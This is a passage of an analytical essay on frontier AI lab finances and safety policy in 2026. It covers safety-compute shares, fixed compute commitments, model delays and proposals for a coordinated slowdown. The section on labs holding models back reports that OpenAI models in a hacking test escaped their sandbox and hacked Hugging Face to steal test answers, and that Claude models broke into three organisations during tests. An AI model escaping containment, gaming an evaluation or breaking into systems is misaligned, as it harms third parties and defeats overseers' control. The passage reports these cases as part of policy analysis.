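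Neither figure is directly comparable to OpenAI's 20 per cent. OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, whatever it used the chips for, while Anthropic measured a share of its research compute during one week. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of Claude, so 6 per cent of research compute would be roughly 4 per cent of the total. That week may also have been unrepresentative, particularly if a big training run was under way.

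Safety research can employ many people while using a small share of a lab's compute. According to Infobae, Anthropic says such research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. If the July week's 6 per cent share was typical, Anthropic's safety research still used about $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, more than twice what donors had given OpenAI in its years as a nonprofit.

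To do more safety research, a lab would have to take chips from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) built an economic model of that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In it, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without taking too much service away from customers or delaying new capabilities too long. A chip does the same amount of safety research wherever it comes from. Taking a chip from capability research also delays more powerful models, which gives researchers longer to learn how to make them safe. But the world is then exposed for longer to the risks of each generation of models, and customers wait longer for better ones.

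Whether the chips for safety work should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid development is over. If they stand to gain a great deal, delay does more harm, and the chips should come from customers. If they stand to gain less, some should come from capability research as well. In Gan's baseline case, moving customers' compute into safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Cutting capability research too lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

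Those percentages depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. A lab would also find it hard to divert many chips from serving customers, because customer revenue pays for the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers.

### Can a lab with fixed bills afford to slow down?

Anthropic disclosed $417 billion of compute and infrastructure agreements in its October prospectus. If it paid that evenly over seven to ten years, roughly the length of its contracts with Google and Amazon, it would owe about $42–60 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $67 billion a year at that pace.

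Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and investors bought about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November. The total, roughly $213 billion, would have covered those payments for three and a half to five years without any revenue.

By November, Anthropic's spending commitments had grown to $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half averages around $106 billion a year, close to the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals once suppliers have delivered everything.

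| Assumption | Compute bill per year | Revenue per year | How long $213 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $417 billion over ten years, no revenue | $42 billion | None | 5 years |
| $417 billion over seven years, no revenue | $60 billion | None | 3.5 years |
| Half of $900.9 billion by the end of 2030, no revenue | $106 billion | None | 2 years |
| The same bill, revenue stays at its third-quarter pace | $106 billion | $67 billion | 5.5 years |
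| The same bill, revenue falls by half | $106 billion | $34 billion | 3 years |

These are averages, and the real payments are uneven. Anthropic owes less than $106 billion in the year to September 2027, so it would have to pay more than that in some later years. The table also leaves out Anthropic's other costs, such as staff, marketing and cloud companies' fees. Those came to about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as compute. If they continued at that rate, the money in the fourth row would last a little under four years, and the money in the last row about two and a half.

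On these figures, Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months. Delaying one for years would be much harder, because the company would be using up its reserves while asking investors for the money to order its next computers.

Anthropic's income could also fall quickly. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and two customers reportedly accounted for about a fifth of the total. A business that finds a better model can cut its spending on Claude within days, but Anthropic's largest contracts run for years.

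The cost also depends on what the lab stops doing. Withdrawing a popular model loses sales immediately, whereas stopping a training run frees chips, many of which can be used to serve customers. Anthropic told investors that demand for Claude had consistently exceeded the compute available to meet it, so it could probably have sold much of the capacity freed by a pause in training, which might even have increased its revenue for a while.

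### When labs held models back

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into another company's computers. In July, it was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had removed their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how the models looked for existing solutions to one of the tests instead of solving it. They got out of the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers.

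OpenAI took days to realise what had happened. It later shut down the unreleased model permanently, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*. In early September it disclosed that it had paused some training because of the incident, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic had meanwhile searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, beginning in April.

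Anthropic revealed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This delay and OpenAI's pause are the clearest cases of a lab choosing to stop work on a model. It is hard to say how much either lab gave up without knowing how long it waited and how it used its chips in the meantime.

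In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations got access so that they could secure their own software. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* lists this and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber as examples of companies voluntarily holding models back. About two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Anthropic was short of compute for its other models, so it could have used the chips that were not running Mythos Preview for those.

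The US government also imposed delays. In June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about hacking. Similar concerns had already blocked Anthropic's Fable that month. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" at first, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The delay was not OpenAI's choice, though it still had to pay for its computers while it waited.

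A lab can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on its 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research. It found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores on Anthropic's main measure of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

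Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Whatever the figure, Anthropic's decisions to hold back particular models had not slowed its overall progress.

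### Why labs changed their safety policies

Anthropic's main safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, said the original idea was that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had become too capable for it to control and keep safe. Anthropic loosened the pledge in 2026. The headline of the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* attributes the change to competition.

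Anthropic took a similar position with investors. According to Thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow its development alone because it thinks a slowdown would do no good unless the whole industry took part. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate more of its own AI research. This is a big change from a promise to stop when its own models became too dangerous, because the decision to stop now depends partly on what other labs do.

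When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had already said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and check that it would not significantly increase the overall risk. Google dropped its pledge on weapons that year, but that decision was about its customers rather than the cost of developing AI.

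In these explanations, the companies mention rivals but not compute bills. That is weak evidence that the bills did not matter, because a company would rather blame careless competitors for a looser safety rule than admit it needed the money. But the concern about rivals seems genuine, since a lab that stops while others continue can lose customers without preventing anyone else from building the dangerous model.

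Anthropic's revised policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### Proposals to slow down together

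Labs might agree to slow down together even if none will do so alone. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,290 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sutskever, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed it, but Altman did not.

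On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, he proposed a three-stage plan and said it should not sacrifice commercial advantage or American leadership in AI. Five days later, as part of this effort, Anthropic published its figures on safety compute. It also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems and data.

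Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call, according to Globes, but industry leaders disagreed about how to carry it out. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves, while Zuckerberg wanted them to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Many opponents also worry that China would overtake the United States. Transformer had predicted in July that this objection would weaken, because the Chinese government faces the same dangers and would also restrict its companies. A government that doubts China would do this has good reason to want a way to check first.

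On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety, whereas Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about who will slow down and by how much.

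In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. Labs could still use the chips they have to pay for. In the paper's example, a lab cuts capability research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Each company would record each job's chip-hours and details such as the type of work in a database, then publish the totals.

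A lab could try to cheat by labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its gaps. They think further auditing could bring the error to about 6 per cent. If capability research were capped at 20 per cent, an error of six percentage points would still let a lab do 30 per cent more of it than the rules allowed.

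Somebody would also have to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave useful capability research outside the limit. Counting everything a lab does would be simplest, but they prefer a narrower rule so that labs can spend their remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to their models. Anthropic applied some of the same caution when it counted work that benefits safety and capabilities equally as capability research.

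In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. Governments would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automated research and give any lab that crossed one incentives to move resources into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The group wants to avoid rules that put careful labs at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies, and is not sure a slowdown's benefits would outweigh the risk of bad regulation.

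At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on common limits based on a different measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in the scaling laws. The limit would therefore apply to what a model had learned rather than to how many chips a lab used, so a lab could not escape it by training more efficiently.

Perplexity misses much of what makes a model useful. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4, although OpenAI had spent almost three years improving its models by other means. Labs also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

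### Compute bills and rivals

Compute bills and competition affect different decisions. If Anthropic had its present compute contracts but no rivals, it could stop training new models for a year and sell the spare computing power to customers, who would have no better model to switch to. It could not so easily stop serving those customers, because it would still have to pay for its contracts. If it faced competition without those contracts, it would have no fixed compute bills, but customers and staff might still leave if it paused research.

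Competition therefore better explains why labs are reluctant to slow their research alone. When Anthropic published its measurements, it said it would expect the numbers to change if labs coordinated a slowdown. Coordination would not reduce what Anthropic owes Google or Amazon, but it would stop competitors from getting ahead while Anthropic waited.

OpenAI's refusal to give chips to its Superalignment team is harder to classify. Competition was part of the reason OpenAI's managers were short of compute and wanted to release products. But the company signed its largest supply contracts after the team was disbanded, so the cost of those contracts cannot explain how the team was treated.

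Compute contracts can still make competition more dangerous for a lab. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Anthropic has less time to win customers back with its next model than a company with small fixed costs would, because its compute payments continue even if customers leave.

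If all the labs agreed to develop new models more slowly, the risk of losing customers to a faster rival would fall, but Anthropic would still owe an average of about $106 billion a year through 2030. To pay that from sales, it would have to raise its revenue by more than half during the slowdown.
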